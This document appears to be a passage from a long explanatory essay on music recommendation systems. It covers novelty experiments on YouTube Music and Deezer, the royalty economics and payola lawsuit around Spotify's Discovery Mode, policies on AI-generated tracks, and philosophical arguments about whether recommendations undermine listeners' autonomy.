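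*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a similar addition to Dewu, another Chinese shopping app. A language model uses a person's searches from the past 30 days to suggest up to 16 interests they might have, and the app retrieves 40 items for each. In a test on 10% of users, two measures of novelty rose by almost 5%, while measures of variety and engagement rose by 0.3% or less. Once people had responded to the new items, the feedback loop spread these interests to the rest of Dewu's recommender, whereas on YouTube Music it cancelled one attempt to spread new interests.

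### Six experiments on YouTube Music

Ranganathan and colleagues tested six ways to get more new or unheard music onto the YouTube Music homepage. They compared each with the same unchanged homepage for two weeks, with millions of visitors a day. New music means songs and albums up to seven days old, while unheard music can be any age. In the table, a dash means no statistically significant change.

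| Change to the system | Engagement with releases from the last day | Engagement with releases from the last seven days | Engagement with unheard music | Artist diversity | Total homepage engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost new releases | – | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Spread out items by release age | – | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
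| Correct for screen position | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Boost items with uncertain predictions | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |

The simplest change multiplied the score of every new release. These releases appeared much more often for the first few days, but the increase disappeared within a few more. Suppose the model gives a new song a 10% chance of a click, and a boost of 1.5 raises its score to 15%, above a familiar song at 12%. The new song now appears often, but only 6% of people click on it. The model retrains on those results and lowers its estimate to 6%, so even the boosted score of 9% is below the familiar song's 12%. The rules that demote over-displayed items took effect even faster.

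The system was partly working as intended, since in this example a song that 20% of people clicked on would have kept its place. But the boost did not depend on whether a release suited the listener, so many of the extra appearances were probably poor matches.

Spreading out items by release age reduced artist diversity because it competed with the rules that already spread out artists. Giving recent days more weight in training was meant to help new releases, whose only data come from those days, but it made no clear difference to them.

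Correcting for screen position did the most for unheard music. People click more on songs at the top of the screen, and the ranker can treat the extra clicks as a sign of stronger preference. Suppose 30% of people click on a familiar song at the top and 20% on an unheard song lower down. If the top position doubles the odds of a click, removing that advantage halves the familiar song's odds from 3:7 to 3:14, a chance of about 18%, so the unheard song should rank higher. The engineers added a small network that learned the effect of position and device during training, and removed it when the model ranked songs for listeners. The least-shown fifth of items then appeared 9.2% more often.

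The same correction reduced engagement with new releases because many of them, especially those by popular artists, had benefited from the bias. It also gave the ranker no new information about songs with no listening history. Such a correction can be too strong. Songs are at the top partly because people like them, and the small network may learn some of that preference as if it were an effect of position.

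Boosting uncertain items had the largest effect on new releases, because the model has little data on them. The engineers added a part to the model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and raised each item's score in proportion. This boost probably lasted better than the blanket one because it shrinks as the model learns about a song. But it did little for older songs a listener hadn't heard, because the model already had plenty of data on them from other listeners.

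Ranganathan and colleagues don't explain why artist diversity fell. It may be because an artist's new album and its songs arrive together, all with little data, so the boost raises several items by the same artist.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the boost. When the engineers added the uncertainty estimate but didn't use it to rank anything, engagement with releases from the last day still rose by 5.32%. They can't fully explain this rise, though training the model on an additional task may have improved its other predictions. So the boost may account for only about 2.4 of the 7.75 percentage points, and the margins of error on the two results overlap.

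Using the same estimates in training had a narrower benefit. The model concentrated on songs released that day and then moved on to the next day's releases, which left less weight for older unheard music. When the engineers combined this change with the position correction for one week, artist diversity rose by 0.90%, but the gain for the newest releases was no longer clear and total homepage engagement fell by 0.43%.

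None of the six changes improved every measure, and a service that wants "discovery" has to decide whether it means new releases or old songs that a person hasn't heard. The experiments measured engagement, not serendipity. A 4.70% rise in engagement with unheard music could come from Beatles fans playing John Lennon songs they hadn't heard. The experiments lasted two weeks, which is too short to learn whether people went on to value what they found.

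### New albums on Deezer

Deezer's editors could recommend only a small share of new releases. Its "New releases for you" row showed albums by a person's favourite artists first, then albums that editors had picked for each genre, updated weekly. *Let's Get It Started* (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how Deezer replaced the editors' picks in 2023 with a model that estimates where a new album will sit in Deezer's embedding. The model uses details such as the artist and label, along with any early listening data, and updates its estimates every four hours.

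In tests from March to May 2023, people clicked 6% more often on what the row displayed. The number of different new albums displayed each week tripled, while the number that received clicks rose by half, so many of the additional albums received no clicks.

Deezer also tested Thompson sampling as a way to explore albums that the model might underrate. The method gives each album a range of plausible scores, draws one score at random from each range, and ranks the albums by those draws. Suppose one album has an estimated score of 0.10, give or take 0.01, and another 0.07, give or take 0.04. Ranking by the estimates would always put the first album ahead, but Thompson sampling puts the second ahead about 23% of the time, and less often if further data confirm that it is worse.

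This version did no better than the one without exploration. Briand and colleagues suggest that the favourite artists' albums took the most visible places, leaving exploration to places that fewer people saw. Albums also left the row after seven days, which gave the system little time to learn.

### Is planned surprise still serendipity?

Some people would say that a recommender can't produce serendipity because serendipity has to happen by accident. If a service predicts that someone will like a song and puts it on their homepage, chance plays little part. A person who opens Discover Weekly to find unfamiliar songs is also looking for something, even if they don't know what. Melo and Carvalhais (2017), in *Valuably Unsought*, argue for distinguishing natural serendipity from the artificial kind that digital systems offer.

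Binst and Smets argue that planning does not rule out serendipity. They distinguish the designer's goal, the opportunities a system provides and the listener's experience. A service can plan the first two but cannot guarantee the third, because varied recommendations will broaden someone's taste only if they are open to it. This fits an older view, which *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* attributes to van Andel, that an unsought discovery needs a prepared mind to recognise its value.

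The disagreement is partly about whose point of view counts. A friend who leaves a record on someone's table may have planned it for weeks, but the person who finds it did not expect it. By the definition used here, a recommended song can be serendipitous in the same way. The objection still applies when surprises become routine. If every fifth song is unfamiliar, listeners will come to expect unfamiliar songs, though a particular one might still surprise them.

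It also matters why the service planned the surprise. Someone who thinks they found a song by luck would probably feel differently about it if they learned a record label had paid for it to appear.

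## Whose interests does a recommendation serve?

Artists and labels can pay for recommendations on Spotify without an upfront fee. In a programme called Discovery Mode, they accept a lower royalty on some plays, and in return Spotify's recommender is more likely to pick their songs.

A recommendation involves at least four parties. The listener wants a song they will enjoy. The service wants to keep the listener subscribed and its own costs down. A label wants plays for its own songs, even if another label's song would suit the listener better. The artist wants plays and proper pay for them, but a label may trade some of that pay for exposure.

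These interests usually align. If someone falls in love with a new song, they keep their subscription, and the label and artist earn royalties. The interests conflict when two songs would suit the listener about equally well and one of them costs the service less.

### What a lower royalty is worth to the service

Spotify sets aside a share of its revenue for rights holders and divides most of it according to their share of plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Moving a play from one ordinary song to another therefore changes who gets the money but hardly affects what Spotify pays in total. Steering listeners saves Spotify money only if some plays carry a lower rate.

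Suppose a subscriber pays $12 a month and plays 1,000 songs, 400 of which the service picks. An ordinary play costs the service 0.6 cents on average, and a discounted one costs 30% less, or 0.42 cents.

| Discounted songs among the 400 picks | Royalties | Left for the service | Loss of subscribers that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $6.00 | |
| 40 | $5.93 | $6.07 | 1.2% |
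| 200 | $5.64 | $6.36 | 5.7% |
| 400 | $5.28 | $6.72 | 10.7% |

If half of the picks are discounted songs, the service gains 36 cents a month from each subscriber, or $360,000 from a million subscribers, while each listener still pays $12. Poorer recommendations could drive people away, and this risk, shown in the last column, restrains the service. A boost too small for listeners to notice carries little of that risk.

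### How Discovery Mode works

In 2020, Spotify launched Discovery Mode, which lets an artist's team or label pick songs to promote each month. Spotify's recommender treats each choice as an extra signal, which makes the song more likely to come up but doesn't guarantee it. In return, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from plays of those songs in the contexts where the boost applies. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these contexts as Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix, such as Daily Mixes and Mood Mixes. Plays elsewhere earn the full royalty.

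The commission applies to every play of the song in those places, including plays it would have had without the boost. A song with 1,000 such plays a month at 0.6 cents earns $6.00. At the lower rate, it needs 1,429 plays to earn the same, which is 43% more. If plays rise only to 1,300, the song earns $5.46, and the label needs another 90 full-rate plays elsewhere to make up the difference. Those could come from people who hear the song on Radio and then save it.

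Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, a page aimed at artists, reports that in the first month artists using the tool see on average 50% more saves, 44% more additions to playlists and 37% more followers. These figures come from statistical modelling and don't include plays. Spotify also encourages artists to switch the tool on when a song is going viral, but doesn't explain how its model accounts for the saves such a song would gain anyway.

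Artists who want to use Spotify's Discovery Mode themselves generally need at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs, each with at least 20 recent plays in the places where the boost applies, although Spotify presents the tool as open to artists at any stage of their career because it needs no budget. The tool therefore mostly helps songs that the recommender already plays. A music distributor's *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ* similarly explains that a chosen song may move up a list it would have been on anyway.

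Rights holders might also feel they have no choice but to opt in. During the pilot, members of the US House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned Spotify's chief executive that Discovery Mode could set off a "race to the bottom" in royalties. Two years later the artist Luca Lush called it a prisoner's dilemma, according to Mixmag's *Spotify under fire for 30% “exposure charge” for artists using Discovery Mode*. For example, if two labels shared 1,000 plays equally and one could get 800 by opting in alone, the other would be left with 200.

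| | Label B stays out | Label B opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Label A stays out | A earns $3.00, B earns $3.00 | A earns $1.20, B earns $3.36 |
| Label A opts in | A earns $3.36, B earns $1.20 | A earns $2.10, B earns $2.10 |

Each label earns more by opting in, whatever the other does. If both opt in, they get the same number of plays as before but earn 30% less, and the service keeps the $1.80. But if opting in alone brought a label fewer than 714 plays, it would lose money by doing so, and both labels would be better off staying out. Spotify's pages for artists don't give the size of the boost. The example also ignores later full-price plays, which could make opting in worthwhile for both.

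Listeners can learn about Discovery Mode if they look for it. In its guide to recommendations, Spotify acknowledges that commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may influence what it recommends, and describes the programme as an example. Spotify says it recommends only songs listeners will probably enjoy. The guide does not identify which songs in a listener's Daily Mix are in the programme. Spotify's *User Guidelines* forbid users to accept payment to influence what goes on their own playlists.

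### The payola lawsuit

In November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company in a federal court in New York, calling Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying a broadcaster to play a record. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she argues that listeners pay for recommendations that reflect their taste but get ones shaped by hidden commercial deals. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept hearing artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber.

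Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices* reports that Spotify rejected the allegations. The company said that Discovery Mode plays no part in Discover Weekly or its AI DJ, two of the features Capolongo named, and that many independent artists use Discovery Mode. Capolongo's experience is also weak evidence of payment, because popularity bias alone could fill someone's recommendations with Drake. Only Spotify's records could show whether a discount had moved a particular song up.

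On 30 April 2026 the judge sent the dispute to arbitration, as Spotify's terms of use require, and dismissed the claims Capolongo had brought on behalf of other subscribers. *Capolongo v Spotify* (Koeltl, 2026) records her argument that arbitration would cost $215 to start, while she could expect to recover only about $5 to $21. The judge replied that the arbitrator could make the losing side pay, and that the Supreme Court allows companies to rule out class actions. As of July 2026 there was no class action, settlement or payout, according to *Spotify Payola Class Action* (Levine, 2026). No court has decided whether Discovery Mode deceives listeners.

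According to the law firm Benesch, the Texas Attorney General demanded information in April 2026 from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about undisclosed payments for visibility. The demands are part of an inquiry and do not establish that any service accepted such payments. A later section covers the law on disclosure.

### How much a placement is worth

Labels have little reason to give up royalties for placement unless it increases plays. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel measured that effect in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (2021) by looking for sudden changes in a song's streams when it joined a major Spotify playlist and when it left. Simply comparing songs on playlists with other songs would exaggerate the effect, because editors often choose songs that are already gaining popularity.

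Being added to Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist that had 18.5 million followers at the time, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams. These were worth an estimated $116,000 to $163,000, or about 0.6 to 0.8 cents a stream. Spotify's New Music Friday playlists also made songs more likely to succeed, including songs by new artists.

These estimates are for editorial playlists in the late 2010s, when personalised streams were less important. Spotify says Discovery Mode does not operate in its editorial playlists, so the estimates show how much influence Spotify has, but not that anyone paid for it.

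Aguiar and Waldfogel, with Sarah Waldfogel, then tested whether the editors used this influence fairly. They compared the later streams of songs that editors had ranked equally on New Music Friday. If independent songs ranked tenth went on to get fewer streams than major-label songs ranked tenth, the editors had placed the independent songs higher than their later success justified. In the 2017 lists, they found a bias towards independent labels and some evidence of a bias towards women. This runs against the suspicion that the playlists favour major labels, at least for those lists. But major labels spend more on marketing, which could raise their songs' later streams even if the editors judged the music fairly.

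### Recommendations as a bargaining tool

A service that can move plays from one label to another can use this power in negotiations. Suppose a typical subscriber plays a label's songs 500 times a month, the service pays the label 0.6 cents per play, and the label asks for 0.7 cents. If nothing else changes, the label's monthly income from that subscriber rises from $3.00 to $3.50. But if the service responds by moving 100 of those plays to other labels, that income falls to $2.80. The label loses money by asking for more if the service moves at least 72 of the 500 plays. The label can threaten to withdraw its catalogue, and this threat is stronger if it owns songs that people search for by name.

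*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models Discovery Mode with one service and two competing labels. Listeners can pick songs themselves, which takes effort, or leave the choice to the service, which steers them towards whichever label is cheaper. If it steers too far, listeners choose more of the songs themselves and won't pay as much for the subscription. A discount from a label makes further steering worthwhile for the service, even if it has to lower its subscription price. Listeners then put more effort into correcting the service's choices, which counts in the model as a loss to the market as a whole.

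Discovery Mode can help or harm the label with the cheaper music. If the service would not have steered listeners without the discount, both the label and the service gain. If the service already favoured that label, the label may have to accept a lower rate to keep its position. Suppose label A charges 0.5 cents and label B charges 0.6, so the service favours A. B then offers a 30% discount, bringing its price to 0.42 cents. A has to offer a discount too or lose its place, and it may end up with about as many plays as before at a lower rate.

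In the model, major labels have another reason to sign artists from smaller competitors. When a major label owns more of the music people want, listeners react more strongly to steering, so the service does less of it.

These results assume that the service has no competitors and knows exactly what listeners like, and that all listeners have the same tastes. Real subscribers can move to another service, which should limit steering. In an earlier model by Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin, the service steered listeners less when they could avoid its recommendations by searching for music themselves.

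### Cheaper music in mood playlists

A service can also save money by filling its playlists with music that costs it less. In "The Ghosts in the Machine" (*Harper's Magazine*, December 2024) and the book *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify did this. Drawing on interviews with former employees and on internal records and messages, she described a programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied background music on terms better for Spotify's margins.

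According to Pelly, by 2023 the team behind the programme was monitoring several hundred playlists. More than 150 of them, including Deep Focus and Ambient Relaxation, consisted almost entirely of this music. Much of it appeared under invented artist names, and the musicians who made it often gave up ownership of the recordings for a flat fee. A Spotify spokesperson denied that the company encouraged staff to add the tracks to playlists.

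Pelly's documents are good evidence that the programme existed, but it is harder to establish why a particular track was on a particular playlist. An editor could have chosen a quiet piano piece for Deep Focus because it was cheap, because it suited the playlist, or both. Gambato and Sandrini point out that cheap music makes the most economic sense in playlists that people use as background, since those listeners take little notice of what is playing. Someone who wants quiet music to study to may lose nothing by it, but the musicians whose work would otherwise have been on the playlist lose plays and income.

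### AI-generated tracks

AI has made background music even cheaper to produce. According to TechSpot, bots upload about 100,000 tracks to Spotify every day, and AI probably generated a large share of them. As noted earlier, Spotify kept more than 50 million spam or "slop" tracks out of its recommendations in 2026. At 100,000 a day, bots would have uploaded only about 29 million tracks that year by the October announcement, so the 50 million must include older tracks or tracks from other uploaders.

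Spotify also said in October that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks from the service altogether, but EconoTimes notes that it didn't say over what period. The number may not be new, because eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025) reported the same figure a year earlier, for the previous 12 months. The tracks may not all be AI-generated, though news reports often describe them that way. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* defines the problem more broadly, to include mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, all of which people can produce without AI.

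In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles that present an AI-generated identity as an artist. According to TechRepublic's *Spotify to Flag AI 'Personas' and Keep Them Out of Recommendations*, Spotify leaves these artists out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless the listener already follows them, though people can still find them by searching. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how they made the music. A real person who uploads fully AI-generated songs under their own name can therefore still appear in recommendations, unless Spotify classes the songs as spam.

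In 2025 Deezer began labelling fully AI-generated tracks and leaving them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. That November it was receiving about 50,000 of them a day, roughly a third of all new tracks. YouTube Music introduced AI labels in 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*).

These exclusions mainly protect artists and labels. Because Spotify divides a share of its revenue according to plays, each play of a spam track mostly takes money from other rights holders rather than from Spotify. A service's incentive would change if it commissioned AI-generated tracks at a low rate for its own mood playlists. This possibility is an inference from the economics, and the published policies and figures do not show it happening.

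### Does shuffle favour cheaper songs?

Some listeners suspect that shuffle plays cheaper songs first. Spotify's terms of use, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, allow commercial considerations to influence the selection and placement of content in any part of the service. The clause is broad enough to cover shuffle, but it is not evidence that shuffle favours cheaper songs. Spotify's descriptions of its shuffle modes mention recent plays and random order, but not cost.

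Discovery Mode would give Spotify no reason to move promoted songs forward when someone shuffles their own playlist either, because the commission doesn't apply there and Spotify would pay the full royalty. Commissioned music might be cheaper wherever it plays, but moving it forward would save money only in playlists that mix it with ordinary songs. The suspicion is more plausible for Smart Shuffle, which adds recommended songs to the queue. Spotify says cost may influence its recommendations in general, but it doesn't list Smart Shuffle among the places where Discovery Mode applies.

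Listeners could test the claim for Standard Shuffle much as Froelich and colleagues tested the iPod, if enough artists revealed which of their songs were in Discovery Mode each month.

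## When does a recommendation weaken a listener's autonomy?

Someone who enjoys every song on a personalised station might still object on learning that the service picked some of them partly because it pays lower royalties on them. Their complaint would be about autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their choices by values and preferences they would endorse on reflection. Taking advice, such as a friend's recommendation of a record, doesn't necessarily reduce that capacity. Philosophers disagree about what does. Some look at whether people endorse their own desires, others at what options they have, and others at whether someone is secretly influencing them.

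### Endorsing what you want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Smokers who wish they didn't crave cigarettes have a desire they don't endorse, and in Frankfurt's view their will is not fully their own when they give in to it. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and then accept or change them. He added that this reflection must be free of manipulation, because otherwise someone could condition a person into endorsing almost anything.

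A listener might play rock songs from their schooldays every evening but wish they could get into jazz. A recommender that learns from plays will offer more rock, which suits what the listener wants to hear tonight but not the taste they would like to have. If the listener is happy with rock and has no such wish, the same recommendations do not weaken their autonomy by Frankfurt's standard, even if their listening stays narrow.

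Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate people's wishes about their own desires because recommenders learn from behaviour that reveals little about those wishes. Brown writes mainly about social media and reproduces a simplified formula that gives a post 1 point for a likely "like", 3 for a likely comment and 10 for a likely share, but doesn't measure whether people are glad they saw the post. In music, plays and skips have the same limitation. Martínez Marín, in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, gives the example of someone who thinks the reality show *Love Island* is bad television but likes it anyway. A viewing log would record that person's liking but not their judgement of the show.

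Brown also sees a benefit, because recommendations can prompt people to question who they are. A metal fan who keeps enjoying the country songs a service offers may realise their taste is wider than they thought. But if the service doesn't explain why it recommended those songs, the fan could draw the wrong conclusion, since the reason may be that a flatmate used the same speaker.

The service's picture of a listener may not help much either. In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) point out that a recommender may sort people into categories they wouldn't recognise. Most people could see "dog owner" as part of who they are, but not "bought a novelty sweater". The categories also shift as other users' behaviour changes, so Milano and colleagues think a recommender helps to construct a person's identity rather than tracking one that already exists.

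### Having enough to choose from

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options, and that having many options is not enough. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear but nothing more important. The man makes many choices but has very little control over his life.

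By this standard, a catalogue of 50 million songs doesn't guarantee an adequate range, because a thousand nearly identical piano tracks offer little more choice than ten. A recommender leaves the whole catalogue searchable, but people can't search for music they have never heard of. Milano and colleagues write that limiting the options people see may threaten autonomy, while filtering out irrelevant ones helps. Every homepage does both, because ten slots leave out almost the whole catalogue, whichever songs fill them. It matters more whether those ten songs lead listeners to new music, and how much effort it takes to find the rest.

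Under Raz's account, outright restrictions are more serious than rankings. People on Spotify's free tier can't always pick the song they want, even if they know which one it is, while a paying subscriber with a dull homepage can ignore it.

### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their decision. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, since persuading someone means offering them reasons and coercing them means taking away the alternatives.

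Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people even when it benefits them, because it interferes with how they decide. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm.

Many recommendations fall outside this definition. A playlist labelled "made for you" is an open attempt to influence what listeners play, even if they have no idea how an embedding works. Screen position is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. Putting a song at the top of the screen also gets it more plays. But something has to be at the top, so position alone can't make a ranking manipulative. The service's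 reason for choosing that song must matter too.

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) takes autonomy to require liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, the capacity for intentional action. Varshney argues that recommenders reduce liberty by influencing what people do, and often reduce agency because people must accept a service's terms or go without it. The point about terms is reasonable, but the one about liberty treats influence as if it were control, even though a listener can skip a song in a second.

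Replying to Susser and colleagues in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that manipulation doesn't always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people question social expectations and act only on goals they fully endorse. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses these choices on reflection, yet the app seems to have too much power over her. Klenk and Hancock conclude that she is both autonomous and manipulated.

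The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because Breakthrough works fairly openly and Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert. But Klenk and Hancock also point out that we can always ask where a person's reasons came from, and then where the reasons for those came from. No one could trace all their reasons to a source free of influence, so if autonomy required this, nobody would be autonomous.

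### How relying on recommendations could do harm

Defaults are one cause for concern. Born, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture*, observe that with autoplay, users "have their 'choice' chosen for them". The next song plays unless the listener stops it, so it counts as a play even if the listener does nothing.

It is harder to allow for a recommendation's bias when you can't see where it came from. If a friend who loves progressive rock recommends a 20-minute song, you know to be cautious. A recommender's suggestions come partly from the habits of strangers, and Milano and colleagues note that listeners can see neither who these people are nor the model that combines their habits. Explanations would help, but they can also influence people. For instance, telling someone that a song is popular may make it more attractive.

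A deeper worry is that the system may shape the preferences it is meant to serve. An article in The Conversation about Spotify's daylist, a personalised playlist that changes through the day, argues that taste has no fixed starting point for software to detect. Evidence that recommendations change taste is limited so far, but if they do, a listener's satisfaction is weaker evidence that the service respects their autonomy.

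Parents, friends and schools also shape tastes, so outside influence alone can't stop a taste from being a person's own. The philosopher John Christman suggested asking whether a person would have resisted a desire had they paid attention to how it developed. Someone who came to love techno through a well-matched playlist probably wouldn't have resisted, but they might have if the service had steered them towards techno because its fans were easier to keep subscribed.

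People might also lose practice in choosing. The philosopher Anthony Cross, writing in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* (2026), argues that relying too heavily on services like Spotify and Netflix can reduce people's aesthetic autonomy, their exploration and the satisfaction they get from art. Cross blames systems that aim to hold attention with immediately attractive, effortless content and gradually reshape people's tastes in ways that tie them to the platform. The journalist Kyle Chayka similarly argues in *Filterworld* (2024) that algorithmic feeds flatten culture and encourage passive consumption. Chayka gave up such feeds for a few months and found that choosing took more work and meant more. That is one critic's experience, and critics have more time and reason than most people to look for music.

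Varshney cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter and more predictable. This shows a tool's effect during use. To show that people lose a skill, researchers would have to take the tool away and test whether they had become worse at doing the task without it.

### Judging music for yourself

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, explains why it might matter if people stopped thinking for themselves about art. We happily take pills because a doctor recommends them, but it seems wrong to declare a Thelonious Monk recording brilliant just because a jazz expert said so. Nguyen argues that we try to judge art correctly mainly for the sake of trying. Similarly, Nguyen climbs rocks to relax, which means aiming for the top even though reaching it isn't the point. Accepting an expert's verdict on a recording skips the effort of judging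 it, like looking up the answer to a puzzle.

Nguyen imagines an art lover called Brandon who follows audio tours around museums. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details the tour mentions, and accepts its judgements once he has seen those details for himself. He has direct experience of the art, but he never decides where to look. Nguyen objects to Brandon never going beyond the tours, not to the tours themselves.

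A music recommender has less control than Brandon's tour, because it picks the song but leaves the listener to judge it. Trying a recommended song does not mean giving up one's own judgement, since nobody can judge a song before hearing it. Listeners become more like Brandon if they never look up an artist, replay a song or search for anything the service hasn't offered. Someone who hears a band on Flow and spends the weekend listening to its albums is using the recommendation as a starting point. The Deezer data described earlier suggest that both kinds of listener exist. People who relied most on algorithms were the least likely to return to a given recommended song on their own.

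In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, Riggle objects that accepting other people's judgements can encourage engagement. If you believe a friend who says an album is wonderful, you have a reason to listen closely. Riggle argues instead that valuing art is a social practice in which people exercise and improve their capacities together. This suggests a different weakness in recommenders, since a listener can't argue with one about whether a song is good.

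Nguyen's later paper, *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), describes the habit of not deferring to experts about art as a social norm that people have adopted, like the rules of a game. If so, the norm may not apply to someone who wants quiet piano music while doing their accounts, who would then lose little by letting software choose.

### Delegating, and being guided

People can also decide, after some thought, not to pick their own music. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that choose for people, proposes that delegation depends on how well people can state their preferences in advance, how easily they can check the result, and how much is at stake. Music for cleaning the kitchen does well on all three, because it only has to be lively and a bad song wastes only three minutes. Music that someone will still love in ten years is harder to delegate, because they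 can't describe it before hearing it. Delegation is therefore riskier while a person's taste is still forming.

Consent can also go out of date. Someone who left autoplay on when they opened an account at 19 may never have reconsidered it, and in that case it is hard to count every song it has played since as their choice.

Another reply is that radio and record shops have always guided taste. Born and colleagues recall that radio DJs and the iPod's shuffle button raised similar questions, and they warn against exaggerating what is new. They also stress the scale of automated recommendation, whose effects accumulate over billions of suggestions. Nobody else hears a personalised station, whereas everyone in a town heard the same DJ and could complain to each other about the songs. Record shops also didn't rearrange their stock in response to each customer's hesitations.

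Some listeners use recommenders deliberately to work on their taste. In *Recommendation systems as technologies of the self*, Karakayali, Kostem and Galip (2018) studied users of the listening-log website Last.fm, many of whom wanted more than suggestions and used the site to examine and change their music taste. The title phrase comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for practices through which people try to transform themselves. The researchers still think recommenders can control people, and see a tension between that control and listeners' use of them to change themselves.

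People who join a site to log their listening are unusually interested in their taste, so the Last.fm study probably shows what is possible rather than typical. Still, it is evidence against the idea that recommendation must make listeners passive. Milano and colleagues discuss the anthropologist Nick Seaver's comparison of recommenders to traps, which are built on an understanding of what their targets want. They conclude that because recommenders are so widespread, the question is how people can make the traps work for them.

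### What listeners say about control

Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italians aged 20 to 48 in autumn 2023 for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*. Each interview began with one broad question about music and online platforms and lasted 17 minutes on average. The researchers then looked for emotionally significant words that tended to occur together.

About half of the passages used familiar language, such as "Spotify", "playlist" and "influence". People spoke of influence as part of the relationship, neither good nor bad. In about a fifth of the passages, "algorithm" appeared with more formal words, which Porcaro and Monaldi interpret as a sense of detachment from something distant and powerful. One listener described suggestions of bands similar to their favourites as very useful, although only some were interesting.

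These findings suggest that people can be at ease with a service without understanding how it picks songs. But the opening question included the statement that many studies highlight the influence of recommendations on preferences, so it is unsurprising that participants talked about influence. The reading of "algorithm" as a distant power also depends heavily on the researchers' interpretation of word origins. Porcaro and Monaldi present their conclusions as hypotheses and don't generalise beyond this group.

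*Unknown pleasures* (2023) reports how people responded when an algorithm recommended unfamiliar Australian art music. Listeners valued the music functionally, emotionally and intellectually, so they had several ways of engaging with it even though they had not chosen it.

Krause, North and Hewitt (2015), in *Music-listening in everyday life*, sent text messages to 177 people over a week, asking about any music they could hear. People responded more positively when using devices that let them choose the music. That doesn't show that choosing made the music more enjoyable, since people often have control when they are relaxing at home and lack it in shops. A personalised station gives only partial control, because the listener chooses to start it and can skip songs but doesn't pick them.

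### Autoplay on a run, and a station with promoted songs

A runner's playlist ends after 20 minutes, and autoplay chooses the music for the remaining 40. The runner wants a steady beat and would say so if asked, so there is no problem by Frankfurt's standard. They could have queued a longer playlist, so they had the options that Raz's account requires. They also know that the service picks the songs, so nothing is hidden. Autoplay would weaken the runner's autonomy if they had meant to spend their runs getting to know new albums and it kept them from doing so.

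The run may also affect what the runner hears later. Their hands are busy, so they skip nothing, and the service logs 40 minutes of fast dance music as if they had liked all of it. This may change the next morning's homepage, although the runner agreed only to let software choose music for the run.

Suppose someone plays a personalised station every evening and assumes that their taste alone determines the songs. Of the 40 songs, 10 are in a promotion scheme like Discovery Mode, but 8 of those would have come up anyway. The promotion has changed only two songs, both of which the listener enjoys, and their range of options is practically the same. Whether they endorse the arrangement depends on how they would react to learning about it, and some people would not mind.

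On Susser and colleagues' account, this is the more troubling case, although autoplay chose far more of the runner's music. A listener could learn about the scheme from Spotify's guide to recommendations, but not which songs it had affected, and so would have reason to doubt all 40. Susser and colleagues make a similar criticism of "native advertising", which people are less wary of because it looks like ordinary content. They allow that manipulation may come in degrees, and a promoted song would rank low, below native advertising, because the service still expects the listener to like it.

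### Why Spotify changed its album button

In November 2021, when the British singer Adele released the album *30*, Spotify stopped making shuffle the default on album pages for paying subscribers. Adele had asked for the change, and she publicly thanked the company, writing that "our stories should be listened to as we intended". Spotify said that listeners and artists had long requested it. Subscribers could still shuffle an album with a control on the playback screen.

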